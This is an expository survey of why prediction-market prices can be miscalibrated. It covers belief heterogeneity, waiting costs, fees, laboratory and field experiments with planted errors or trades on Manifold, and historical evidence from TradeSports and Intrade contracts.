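Even when the price equals the mean belief, it can respond too little to information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, illustrate this with a football match between Italy and Denmark. In their example, traders who live further south are more confident in Italy. Everyone then hears that a Danish player is injured and agrees on what the news means. Italian contracts become more expensive, so southerners can afford fewer of them, while northerners can afford more of the cheaper Danish ones. To balance the market, some traders who had been backing Denmark must switch to Italy. The new marginal trader was initially less confident in Italy than the previous one, so the price of the Italian contract rises too little in response to the news.

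The effect can be large. Suppose that traders are risk neutral with fixed budgets, that their initial beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and that news then divides everyone's odds by 9. An observer who began at 50% would now be at 10%. Only the quarter of traders who began above 75% are now above 25%, so by Manski's equation the price is 25 cents. In log-odds, the price has moved only half as far as it should have, so the calibration slope is 2.

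With log utility, the price in this example is 18.4 cents, which equals the traders' mean belief after the news. But that mean has moved too little, because the few traders who were almost certain of the event hardly change their minds and keep the average up. Averaging beliefs that each trader has revised sensibly can give a different result from sensibly revising the average belief, so the price can move too little even when it equals the mean belief.

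Initial beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100% are an extreme assumption, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the favourite-longshot bias shrinks as traders agree more. In one of their examples with risk-neutral traders, a parameter sets how concentrated the beliefs are. If it is 4, half of the money belongs to traders whose initial beliefs are between 43% and 57%. Even this quite ordinary disagreement can produce a noticeable bias. The event that should trade at 10 cents trades at 14.7 cents, and the slope is 1.25.

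The result requires that traders take more risk as they become richer. If their willingness to take risk doesn't depend on their wealth, the price responds correctly. The result also requires that traders keep their initial differences of opinion, which are unrelated to the outcome. If they treated each other's opinions as evidence, their opinions would move closer together and the bias would be smaller. This theory doesn't require private information, unlike the racetrack theory in which people with tips bet late.

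### The cost of waiting

Selling an overpriced longshot can earn less than a savings account, as with the 8-cent contract a year before an election. The problem is worse at 3 cents. Even if the event is impossible, the seller ties up 97 cents for a year to gain 3, while the same money would earn 3.9 cents in savings at 4%. If the true chance is 1%, the contract costs three times what it is worth, but the seller gains only 2 cents on average. With a month to go, the lost interest is only about 0.3 cents, so the trade becomes attractive.

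Page and Clemen, in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, added the cost of tying up money until settlement to Manski's model. Let b be the amount that a trader requires at settlement for each dollar paid today, such as 1.04 for a year at 4% interest. At price p, a trader who believes the probability is q buys "yes" only if q is above p × b, and buys "no" only if 1 − q is above (1 − p) × b. If b is 1.04 and the price is 80 cents, traders buy "yes" if their belief is above 83.2%, buy "no" if it is below 79.2%, and otherwise stay out. The range in which they stay out extends 3.2 points above the price but only 0.8 points below it, because "yes" ties up 80 cents and "no" ties up 20.

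The effect on the price depends on how many traders hold beliefs in the gap. If beliefs cluster around a central value, as they usually would, a favourite loses more buyers than sellers and its price falls, while a longshot loses more sellers than buyers and its price rises. Page and Clemen simulated markets of 10,000 traders and found this compression under both log utility and risk neutrality.

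The model also limits prices, because nobody pays more than 1/b for a contract that can return at most $1. At 4% interest, a favourite with a year to run can't cost more than 96.2 cents, and a longshot can't cost less than 3.8 cents. People did trade outside such limits on Intrade, where Page and Clemen found that the bias was stronger for distant events. They suggested that some of these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the published price. The model also ignores early selling, which lowers the cost of waiting for anyone who expects the price to move soon.

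Interest on open positions is an obvious remedy, and both large exchanges have partly adopted it. As of December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to eligible users in the United States whose monthly balance averages at least $250. The rate can change at any time, and an earlier Kalshi announcement, *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, gave it as 4.05% on both. In March 2026 Polymarket offered 4% a year in only 13 political markets, including the 2028 presidential election, with the stated aim of keeping "long-term pricing accurate". In May its guide still listed 4% on eligible positions.

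The table shows the average gain in cents, before fees, from selling the 3-cent contract a year ahead when the savings account pays 4%.

| True chance | Gain without interest | Gain with 3.5% interest | Gain from a savings account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 3% | 0.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

With Kalshi's interest, selling the contract earns more than saving whenever the true chance is below about 2.5%. Without interest, it never does. Paying interest helps less when traders have better uses for their money. Someone who can earn more than 5.6% a year elsewhere would still not sell the contract when its true chance is 1%. Page and Clemen made a similar point about Intrade, which paid interest only on balances above $20,000. A skilled trader who earns 2% per trade makes more than 10% from five trades in a row, and gives up that opportunity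 by tying up money in a single contract for a year.

### Fees

Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, started from a market whose traders have log utility and beliefs that are right on average, so that without fees the price would equal the true probability. He then added a flat fee of 1 cent per contract on each side. At a price of 10 cents, "yes" costs 11 cents and "no" costs 91, so anyone who believes the probability is between 9% and 11% stays out. These people have the most accurate beliefs, and the price remains fairly accurate without them only because the remaining traders' errors roughly cancel out.

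Fees slightly lower the prices of longshots in this model, unlike waiting costs, which compress prices. With the flat fee, the cheapest contracts cost about 15% less than they are worth. Whelan noted that his result was the opposite of Page and Clemen's and that their traders are risk neutral. But Page and Clemen's simulations with log utility also gave compression, so the more important difference may be who bears the cost. Waiting costs fall mainly on the side that puts up 97 cents, while a flat fee is the same for both sides and so takes a much larger share of the 3-cent stake.

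Buyers of longshots still do worst after fees. Under the flat fee, buyers of the cheapest contracts lose about 25% of what they spend, even though the prices are below the true probabilities. Kalshi's formula, as of 2023, charged each side 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars per contract. At a price of 8 cents, the fee is about half a cent, which is 6.4% of the price of a "yes" but 0.6% of the price of a "no". In the model, this formula moved even the lowest prices only about 3% below the true probability, and buyers at those prices lost about 3.5%. A 7% commission on winnings had similar effects. Betfair and Smarkets charge this kind of commission in Britain, at a lower rate.

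Only one of Whelan's fee schemes made longshots cost more than they were worth. It applied Kalshi's formula at double the rate, but only to winners. Longshots then carried a lower percentage fee on their winnings, which attracted buyers and pushed up the price until the advantage was gone. A researcher who finds that longshot buyers lose money therefore needs to separate losses due to the price from losses due to the fee. Fees also vary within an exchange; as of August 2026, Polymarket charged nothing in some markets, including those on geopolitics.

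### Errors that traders share

In most of these models, traders are right on average, and any bias comes from how they trade. If their average belief is wrong, a price equal to it is wrong by the same amount. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, but traders' beliefs range evenly from 6% to 10%. With log utility, the price is their average belief, 8 cents. Many traders may buy and sell at that price, but even those most eager to sell overestimate the chance. The result is the same if the 8% is a decision weight instead of a belief.

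Better-informed traders can correct a shared error only in proportion to their share of the money. If the true chance is 5%, and the traders who know this hold a fifth of the wealth while everyone else believes 8%, log utility gives a price of 7.4 cents. The informed traders would need five-sixths of the wealth to bring the price down to 5.5 cents.

In this case, making everyone risk neutral with a fixed budget doesn't help the informed traders. The others will buy as many contracts as they can afford at any price below 8 cents, and when a "yes" costs 8 cents, a "no" costs 92. The price therefore stays at 8 cents until the informed traders have more than 92% of the money. On real exchanges, unlike in this model, informed traders can bring in more money from outside, and they have reason to do so as long as the trade pays better than their alternatives.

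## Experiments on markets with planted errors and planted trades

On a real exchange nobody knows the true chance of an event, so it is hard to tell whether traders have corrected a given price. Experimenters can avoid this problem by drawing the outcome from known odds, by giving traders a question with a known answer, or by moving a price by a known amount and seeing whether it returns. But most experimental markets have about a dozen traders and a few dollars at stake, so they are better for studying how a correction works than for estimating how large it would be on an exchange.

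### When laboratory markets pool scattered information

In 1982 the economists Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder published experiments in which only some traders knew what an asset would pay. With repetition, prices moved close to the level they would have reached if everyone had known, and the insiders eventually earned hardly more than the rest. The uninformed traders had evidently learned to infer from the price what the insiders knew.

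In 1988 Plott and Sunder set a harder task, in which no single trader knew the outcome. There were three possible outcomes, X, Y and Z. If the outcome was Y, half the traders learned that it was not X and the other half learned that it was not Z. Together they knew the outcome for certain, but if all three were equally likely at the start, each trader could give Y only a 50% chance. A market that only averaged their beliefs would therefore show severe compression, pricing Y at 50 cents although it was certain, and X and Z at 25 cents each although they were impossible. To do better, traders have to learn from one another's offers. Someone who thinks X has a 50% chance might notice that half the market will sell it at almost any price, and suspect that those traders know it is not the outcome.

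Prices came close to the right level when each outcome had a separate contract, or when a single asset paid every trader the same. They did not when the single asset paid different traders different amounts, since a high bid could then reflect either good information or a high personal payoff. These results came from only a few markets, and Brice Corgnet and four colleagues largely failed to reproduce them when they repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2023. In the larger experiment, traders pooled their information reliably only when the market had both separate contracts and equal payoffs.

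The contracts on prediction exchanges have both. But the laboratory traders held clues that were certainly true and fitted together perfectly, which is rare in an election. If real traders learn less from one another than these did, prices will stay too close to the middle even if everyone interprets their own information correctly.

### Problems that most traders get wrong

A market can also fail because its traders reason badly about information they all share. Colin Camerer tested this in 1987 with two cages of balls. Cage X held one red ball and two black ones, and cage Y held two red and one black. The experimenter chose a cage, with a 60% chance of choosing X, and drew three balls from it, replacing each one before drawing the next. The traders saw the draws and then traded an asset whose value depended on the cage. If one ball was red and two were black, the correct probability of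 X was 75%. But that sample exactly matches the contents of X, so people who judge by resemblance will put the chance higher. Prices were fairly close to the correct values but deviated slightly in the direction that resemblance suggests. The deviation was smaller when the traders had experience.

Ananda Ganguly, John Kagel and Donald Moser used a stronger error, the neglect of base rates, in work published in 1994 and 2000. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and a test that is right 80% of the time indicates that it will happen. The correct probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, because most of the test's positive results are false alarms. Someone who ignores the base rate says 80%. If the base rate is 90% and the test indicates that the event won't happen, the correct answer is 69% and the same mistake gives 20%.

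Ganguly and colleagues found that the price depended a good deal on which traders valued the asset most. In the first case, the biased traders did, and they stayed active and the price was wrong. In the second, the unbiased traders did, and the price moved towards the correct level but on the whole remained closer to the biased one. On an exchange, unbiased traders can act in both cases, because they can also buy "no".

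Kluger and Wyatt's *Are Judgment Errors Reflected in Market Prices and Allocations?* (2004) used the Monty Hall problem to study how many unbiased traders a market needs to correct a pricing error. In this problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. The original door has a 1/3 chance of hiding the prize and the remaining door 2/3, but most people think the chances are equal. When everyone in a group made this error, prices reflected it. Two unbiased traders competing with each other were enough to remove it from prices.

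One unbiased trader might not be enough to correct the price. A contract that pays $1 if the prize is behind the remaining door is worth 67 cents, but biased traders value it at 50. A lone unbiased trader can buy at 51 cents and has no reason to pay more. If there are two, each gains by bidding slightly above the other until the price approaches 67 cents. This works only if the two have enough money to buy everything the others want to sell, which is possible in a small laboratory market but not for an election contract with thousands of buyers.

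Trading also does not help if nobody sees the answer. Siddiqi (2009), in *Is the lure of choice reflected in market prices?*, used a four-door version of the Monty Hall problem to measure a different bias, the appeal of an option that leads to a further choice. Prices showed the bias when individuals did, and Siddiqi concluded that trading alone was not enough to reduce it.

### Confidence and the size of bets

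Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, tested how far self-doubt keeps people who reason badly from influencing prices. They recruited people online to solve 15 problems known to cause errors. In the betting version, 387 people received 100 points after each problem and chose how many to stake on their own answer. The computer put them in groups of ten, each with its own parimutuel pool. Others took part in an auction or a committee vote instead, with very similar results.

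The price of the right answer is its share of the pool. If three people out of ten are right and everyone stakes 50 points, the price is 30 cents. Across all the problems, people who were right staked 65 points on average and people who were wrong staked 47. With those stakes, the price rises to 195/524, or 37 cents. To reach even 50 cents, each of the three would have to stake 2.3 times as much as each of the others. If only one person in ten were right, that person would have to stake nine times as much. This self-selection improves the price, but it can't correct it when hardly anyone knows the answer.

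The average also hides large differences between problems.

| Problem | Common error | Effect of self-selection |
|---|---|---|
| Compound interest | Underestimating exponential growth | Large improvement |
| Reasoning in several steps | Stopping after the first step or two | Large improvement |
| Combining a base rate with a test result | Ignoring the base rate | Almost none |
| Combining reports that share a source | Counting the same information twice | Almost none |
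| Bidding for a company of unknown value | Overlooking that the seller accepts only when the bid is high enough | Slightly worse |

The main reason was the difference in confidence between people who were right and people who were wrong. Enke and colleagues asked another 334 people how certain they were of each answer. The correlation between being confident and being right ranged from −0.13 to 0.39 across the 15 problems, and it was negative in six of them. It predicted quite well which errors betting would reduce, with a correlation across problems of 0.73, or 0.90 when the same people reported their confidence and placed the bets. People were too confident on all 15 problems, but that made little difference to the price, because if everyone is 20 points too sure, everyone stakes more and the balance of bets between right and wrong answers barely changes.

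People probably know they are guessing when they estimate compound interest, whereas someone who counts the same report twice has an answer that feels right. Among the nine problems with enough possible answers to check, confidence tended to be less informative when many people gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that a misleading intuition led them to it. This evidence is tentative, as Enke and colleagues say. The 38 specialists who tried to predict the results, mostly behavioural economists, expected more correction than there was.

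None of the problems was about longshots. The closest ones ask for a probability, and their results are among the less encouraging. In the problem where people judged which of two urns a ball had come from, confidence was almost unrelated to getting the answer right. This is slightly at odds with Enke and Graeber's earlier finding that people who feel unsure give more compressed answers to such questions. But the newer measure counts only exactly correct answers as right, so it doesn't show whether unsure people made larger errors than confident ones, and the size of the errors affects a price.

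Unlike traders on an exchange, people in the experiment bet once, without seeing a price, and could not learn or back someone else's answer. A person who sees their own answer trading at 10 cents may well reconsider. In related experiments, traders who reasoned incorrectly tended to lose faith in their calculations when prices contradicted them, and their errors then had less effect on the price. Enke and colleagues deliberately left out problems that depend on taste, because these have no right answer, so they did not test the behaviour of buyers who simply like longshots.

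### How the list of outcomes changes prices

An exchange's choice of which contracts to list can distort prices. When people judge the chances of N outcomes, their estimates lean towards 1/N for each. Splitting an outcome in two therefore raises the total probability people assign to it, and merging two outcomes lowers their combined probability. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) used four sets of markets to test whether the way a range of outcomes is divided into contracts affects their prices. In the laboratory, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sporting and weather events. The researchers divided the possible values of each quantity into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for another, so each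 group saw three contracts covering the same range. The Journalist's Resource, in a summary with the same title, gives the prices for one question about the temperature in Münster. A contract on 20 to 23.9°C cost 35.4 cents and one on 24°C or more cost 49.6 cents, a total of 85 cents. The group that saw a single contract on 20°C or more paid 70.7 cents.

| Subject | Average extra cost of the two separate contracts |
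|---|---|
| Finance | 26.7¢ |
| Sport | 22.9¢ |
| Weather | 14.9¢ |

These effects are large. Suppose each price is a weighted average of the traders' considered judgement, with weight 1 − a, and an equal split among the three contracts, with weight a. The equal split contributes 2a/3 to the combined price of two separate contracts and a/3 to the price of the merged one, so the difference is a/3. A gap of 14.9 cents implies that a is about 0.45, and the gap for finance implies 0.80. These traders seem to have known very little about the quantities and to have relied heavily on the list of contracts.

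The same mixture produces a favourite-longshot bias that depends on the number of outcomes, not on small probabilities as such. If a is 0.2, an event with a 5% chance trades at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 33.3, or 10.7 cents, in a market with three outcomes. With 20 outcomes it trades at 5 cents, which is what it is worth, and with 50 it is slightly too cheap. A general tendency to overweight small chances would make it too expensive in all three markets.

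Racetrack records allow a rough test because the number of horses varies. According to Caltech, Camerer's university, the researchers used 6.3 million starts from 1992 to 2001 and found that bettors gave longshots higher chances in races with fewer horses. Small fields may differ from large ones in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the laboratory result. The other two sets of data also support partition dependence. In a game lasting several weeks, 456 people traded on basketball play-offs and the football World Cup. The probabilities they stated for separate intervals added up to more than those for the merged intervals, by a median of 20 points for basketball and 15 for football. In 153 markets on economic statistics, where many traders worked for large financial institutions, prices leaned towards equal probabilities for all the listed ranges. Sonnemann and colleagues acknowledge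 that some special theory could explain any one of these results, but argue that only partition dependence explains all four.

In the laboratory, nobody could trade in both groups. If an exchange listed both the merged contract and the two separate ones, a trader could buy the merged contract for 70.7 cents, sell the separate ones for a total of 85 cents, and keep 14.3 cents however the weather turned out. Competition should quickly remove this gap. Competition is much less able to remove the distortion when the exchange lists only one version, because a trader must then know the true probabilities and risk being wrong.

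### Bets placed at random

Experimenters can also plant an error by making a trade that isn't based on any information. The trade's effect on the price should vanish if prices reflect only what traders know, but it may last if traders take the new price as a sign that somebody knows something.

Camerer tried this at racetracks in the 1990s. He chose pairs of horses in the same race with similar odds, bet $500 or $1,000 on one of them at random, and cancelled the bet before the start. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, note that he cancelled after about 12 minutes, and that the effect seemed to have gone within about 20 minutes. The bets visibly changed the odds while they stood and drew slightly more money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero. Because Camerer withdrew his money, other bettors did not have to stake their own to restore the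 odds. The experiment therefore tests whether the effect of a false signal lasts, and is less informative about a bet that stays in the pool.

During the 2000 presidential campaign, Koleman Strumpf made 15 random $500 trades on two linked Iowa Electronic Markets and left them in place. Prices soon returned to roughly their earlier levels. Wolfers and Zitzewitz relied partly on this work when they wrote in 2004 that attempts at manipulation had little effect on prices beyond a short transition. But 15 trades are very few, and because prices move for many other reasons, any remaining effect of a planted trade becomes harder to detect over time. If Iowa prices varied about as much as those in the larger trial described below, the standard error after a week would have been more than three percentage points, and a lasting shift of that size would have gone unnoticed.

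Historical cases have a related weakness. People tried to manipulate American election markets in the early twentieth century and a German one during the 1999 Berlin state election, but nobody knows what the prices would have been without those attempts.

In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some traders a bonus for raising the price of an asset. These traders bid more, but prices were as accurate as in markets without them because the other traders became more willing to sell. However, the other traders knew that there were manipulators and which way they were pushing the price, so they could discount a high bid as probably an attempt to mislead. On an exchange, traders may not know whether such a bid comes from a manipulator, a fan or the best-informed person in the market.

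### The trial on Manifold

The largest experiment took place on Manifold, a site founded in 2021 where users create their own markets and mostly trade in a virtual currency called mana. At the time, $1 bought 100 mana, and users could donate their winnings to charity at the same rate. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" in the first group until the price had risen by five percentage points, bought "no" in the second until it had fallen by five, and made no trades in the third.

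Manifold has an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and sets the price by a formula. The simplest version holds y "yes" contracts and n "no" contracts, prices "yes" at n/(n + y), and keeps the product of y and n constant. If it holds 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. When a buyer pays 105.5 mana (about $1.06), the program adds 105.5 contracts of each kind to its holdings, which brings each to 1,105.5. It then gives the buyer 201 "yes" contracts, which leaves it with 904.5 and returns the product to one million. The price is now 55%.

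| Time since the trade | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

After 60 days, 46 of the markets had settled. In the other 771, the gap was 5.9 points, several times its standard error. Most of the first month's correction came in the first week.

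To explain why prices didn't return all the way, Rasooly and Rozzi simulated markets whose traders had log utility. With 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, a price pushed from 50% to 55% recovered only about 40% of the distance, even though no trader changed their beliefs in response to it. The planted contracts stay in the market, so other traders must hold more "no" contracts to offset them. Cautious traders with limited money will do that only if the price is still somewhat too high. Prices recovered further when there were more traders or when traders started with more similar beliefs. They recovered less when traders moved their beliefs towards the price, and not at all when traders adopted it completely.

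The real markets differed in much the same way.

| Split of the markets | Share closed after a week, higher group | Share closed after a week, lower group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% |
| Volume in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Question also on Metaculus (yes / no) | 47% | 23% |

In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 56 on average, 37% of the gap had closed after a week. Traders on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, had another estimate to check the price against. All the differences are in the direction the theory implies, but only the one for recent volume was significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also did not assign these characteristics at random, and busy markets may be about subjects people know more about.

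Even these markets were tiny, with an average of 27 traders and about $19 in total trading volume when the experiment began. Real money did not clearly help prices recover. In a follow-up with 110 markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, the planted trades cost $15.72 on average and moved prices by four points. The effect was still visible after six days. Among markets with recent trading, about 43% of it had disappeared, compared with 51% in the main experiment.

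Markets with more traders and more volume corrected faster, which suggests that planted trades would fade sooner on the large exchanges. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a price shift of a given size would last longer there, because reversing it takes much more money and because other traders might take a very expensive bet as a sign of good information. Their data can't settle the question. The answer depends mostly on whether traders with plenty of money are watching, and few such traders have reason to watch a market with $19 in it.

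The trial also provides only weak evidence about prices near 0% and 100%. Nobody can lower a price of 4% by five points. Large price moves near 0% or 100% are also expensive with the automated market maker, so the researchers' limit of $2 per trade excluded many longshots and near-certainties.

Random trades don't cause a favourite-longshot bias, because as many push prices up as down. If they have any systematic effect, it is the reverse, because contracts that end up at high prices include more of those that an uninformed buyer has pushed up, as in the example of the forecaster who makes random errors. A leftover error of 3.75 points, half the gap after a week, adds only 0.0014 to the Brier score. Manifold's markets were well calibrated overall, with about 40% of those priced near 40% resolving as "yes". Trades that keep coming from one side matter more. People who buy longshots for fun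 behave much like the experimenters, since they buy for reasons unrelated to the true chance, and in thin markets other traders may not undo even half of the effect within two months.

Trading can also introduce an error. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. Almost all opened at 50%, and 45% resolved as "yes". In markets about outside events, other traders quickly lowered the price towards the actual frequency of such events. They did not do so in the personal markets, where final prices were 4.4 points too high on average, compared with 0.9 for outside events. Markets on outcomes that the person would not want, such as falling ill, were not overpriced. Much of the eventual correction came from the person concerned, whose orders accounted for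 38% of the movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events. The other traders, typically nine, had little information beyond the stated goal.

### A simulated trader with a great deal of money

No experimenter has the budget to place random trades large enough to move a presidential market. The effect of large trades on prices has become a more pressing question since exchanges relaxed their limits on how much each trader could stake. In 2024 a French trader bet about $45 million on Polymarket that Donald Trump would win, and Trump's price rose for a time. The bet shows how much one person can now spend, but it is hardly evidence of a mistake, since Trump won.

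Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated such a trader, known as a whale, in an election market. Their artificial traders differed in wealth, caution and expertise. In every round, each one received a noisy reading of public opinion, combined it with the previous estimate and placed an order. The price then rose or fell with the balance of orders. A whale who overestimated one side moved the price in proportion to the whale's share of all the money multiplied by the size of the overestimate. The same product applies when traders have log utility, so a trader with a fifth of the wealth who is 10 points too optimistic raises the price by two points.

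These shifts were temporary in the simulation, but they lasted longer when the other traders learned slowly or followed the price instead of their own information, much as in the model that Rasooly and Rozzi used for Manifold. Their duration depends heavily on the assumed weight that traders give to their old estimate in each round. In the standard version this weight averages 0.3, so after three rounds an error in a trader's estimate shrinks to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3% of its original size. With a weight of 0.9, 73% of the error would remain.

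The simulated traders also have an advantage that Manifold's users mostly lacked, because each of them receives new information about the true answer in every round, and that information is accurate on average. This is a reasonable model of a campaign with daily polls or a game in progress. When nothing new appears about a question for months, traders have little evidence to check the price against, and a whale's error could last as long as the effects of the planted trades did.

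## Prices on the earlier exchanges and inside companies

Researchers compared prices on TradeSports and Intrade with later outcomes and with prices on a larger, more professional market, and found that longshots usually cost too much. The error was large in political contracts with months to run and small in contracts that settled within a day. Results from markets inside companies varied, and at Google longshots were too cheap.

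### The S&P 500 contracts of 2003

In the summer of 2003, TradeSports offered eight contracts on where the S&P 500 share index would end the year. Each paid $100 if the index finished in its range. Professional traders in Chicago were trading options on the same index. An option's payoff depends on how far the index ends above or below a set level, so a full set of option prices implies a price for each range. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared the two markets on July 23, when the index stood at 985.

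| Index at the end of 2003 | TradeSports bid | TradeSports ask | Price implied by options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 and over | $2 | $6 | $2.50 |
| 1,100 to 1,199 | $11 | $16 | $13.20 |
| 1,000 to 1,099 | $28 | $33 | $33.30 |
| 900 to 999 | $25 | $30 | $30.50 |
| 800 to 899 | $14 | $19 | $13.00 |
| 700 to 799 | $3 | $8 | $5.00 |
| 600 to 699 | $4 | $7 | $2.00 |
| Under 600 | $5 | $8 | $1.00 |

The index would have had to fall by 39% in about five months to finish under 600. Option traders in Chicago valued a contract on that outcome at $1, but on TradeSports the bid was $5 and the asking price was $8. The evidence of overpricing is weaker at the top of the table. The bid for 1,200 and over was below the option price, so nobody could profit by selling that contract, and only the midpoint of $4 looks too high. The contract for 700 to 799 was priced about right. The table is therefore clearer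 evidence that the contract on a crash was overpriced than that longshots were overpriced in general, although Wolfers and Zitzewitz saw similar patterns in contracts on crude oil, gold and exchange rates.

The gap allowed an arbitrage, a pair of trades that together make money whatever happens. A trader could sell the lowest contract for $5 and spend about $1 on options that would pay roughly $100 if the index fell below 600. The options would cover the $100 owed if the index fell that far, so the trader would keep about $4 either way. According to Wolfers and Zitzewitz, the opportunity lasted for most of the summer and reappeared in 2004.

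The exchange's rules partly explain why the mispricing persisted. TradeSports required sellers to deposit their largest possible loss, so each sale tied up $95 until the end of the year, and fees could take another 80 cents. The trader would have earned $3.20 on an outlay of about $96, or 3.3% in five months. That was still a good return when short-term interest rates were about 1% a year, so forgone interest can't explain the whole gap.

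The trade was also slightly risky and very small. The options expired 13 days before the contracts, and a crash in between would have left the trader owing $100 with nothing to cover it. Selling 100 contracts would have earned $320, if there were that many buyers at $5, which is little reward for a professional with access to the Chicago market. Errors that were easier to exploit did not last. When two online exchanges listed the same contract on Arnold Schwarzenegger becoming governor of California that autumn, their prices moved together so closely that traders could almost never profit by buying on one and selling on the other.

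Option prices are also imperfect measures of probability, because they usually include a premium for protection against a crash. The true chance was therefore probably below 1%, which makes the TradeSports price look even less accurate. The index finished the year at about 1,112, but that result is compatible with either set of prices, so it is almost no help in judging between them.

### Long-dated contracts on Intrade

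Page and Clemen had enough contracts to compare prices with outcomes. Their data covered Intrade markets that began between August 2002 and February 2007 and lasted about a month or more. After they dropped markets with hardly any trading, 1,787 remained, with 512,612 transactions.

Many of these markets depended on each other. If five actors compete for an Academy Award, only one of the five contracts can pay out. A swing towards George W. Bush in 2004 would have affected the contracts on both Florida and Virginia. Page and Clemen therefore grouped linked markets into 597 "competitions", with everything related to Bush's re-election in one of them. They drew ten transactions at random from each competition so that a presidential race with tens of thousands of trades would not dominate the results. To measure the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew new samples of whole competitions and recalculated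 the results each time, because sampling single trades would have treated thousands of bets on one election as separate tests.

The table shows their estimates, with the calibration slope and the buyer's average return before fees calculated from them.

| Markets | Price | Frequency | Calibration slope | Buyer's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20¢ | 15.3% | 1.23 | −23.5% |
| All | 80¢ | 87.4% | 1.40 | +9.3% |
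| Political | 20¢ | 10.9% | 1.52 | −45.5% |
| Political | 80¢ | 92.8% | 1.84 | +16.0% |

In the first row, the log-odds are −1.39 for 20% and −1.71 for 15.3%, and dividing the second by the first gives 1.23. A single line through both points has a slope of 1.32 for all markets and 1.68 for political ones. The curve Page and Clemen fitted to all their data implies a similar slope of 1.25.

Outside politics, prices were only slightly compressed. Waiting costs don't explain why political prices were more compressed, because the sports markets lasted nearly as long as the political ones (236 days on average, compared with 257), and the difference remained when Page and Clemen allowed for the time left. They knew of no established explanation and suggested that more people may try to manipulate political prices. Chance may also have contributed, since the sample contained only 142 political competitions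 from a few years. If favourites happened to do well in those elections, prices would look more compressed than they usually are.

Compression was stronger when settlement was further away, as the waiting-cost model predicts. Page and Clemen's estimates imply a slope of about 1.1 just before settlement and roughly 1.5 with 200 days to go. Page and Clemen acknowledged that prices might also improve because more information becomes available.

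They then tested whether a trader could have profited by finding a strategy in the older half of the markets and applying it to the newer half. Buying every contract above 50 cents and selling every one below earned an average of 9.55%. A more elaborate strategy, based on the exact shape of the curve in the older data, earned 5.25%. But discounting future money at 25% a year would have cancelled the gains from the simple strategy, and 15% would have cancelled those from the elaborate one. These rates are high, though perhaps not for a skilled trader with better uses for the money.

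### The puzzle at very high and very low prices

In Page and Clemen's model, the cost of waiting for a payout distorts prices most near 0 and 1. On Intrade, however, the estimated curve moved back towards perfect calibration at both ends, and people traded at prices where the model predicts no trading. Page and Clemen considered whether only the most patient traders remain at these prices. But no rational trader should accept less than the market interest rate, so they suggested that these traders had motives other than profit.

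They also noted that the gap must shrink at the ends, because a contract at 3 cents can't be overpriced by more than 3 cents. The buyer's percentage loss doesn't have to shrink with it. With a slope of 1.3, a 3-cent contract pays out 1.1% of the time. The error is only 1.9 percentage points, compared with almost 5 in the estimate for 20-cent contracts, but the buyer loses 64% of the stake on average. An error that small would be hard to see on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%. Page and Clemen's method also smooths over prices up to 10 cents away, so their estimate at 3 cents draws on trades at up to 13 cents. The smaller gap at the ends is therefore weak evidence that extreme longshots on Intrade were fairly priced.

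### One-day contracts and the effect of liquidity

The cost of waiting for payment hardly matters when a contract settles the same day. In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Tetlock (2008) studied 46,670 such contracts on TradeSports, covering sports events and the daily level of share indices. A program recorded their prices and standing offers about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. Tetlock's earlier work, cited by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, had found that the exchange's financial contracts were mostly priced efficiently.

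The newer data showed a small favourite-longshot bias. The table gives the average gain or loss to a buyer, in cents per $1 contract, before fees.

| Price | Sport | Financial |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20¢ | −1.65 | −0.30 |
| 20–39¢ | −0.64 | −0.23 |
| 40–59¢ | −0.65 | +2.47 |
| 60–79¢ | +0.82 | +2.81 |
| 80¢ and over | +1.73 | +1.34 |

Fees of up to 0.8 cents would have taken much of the profit from betting against these errors. But a loss of 1.65 cents on a 10-cent sports contract is still about a sixth of the stake.

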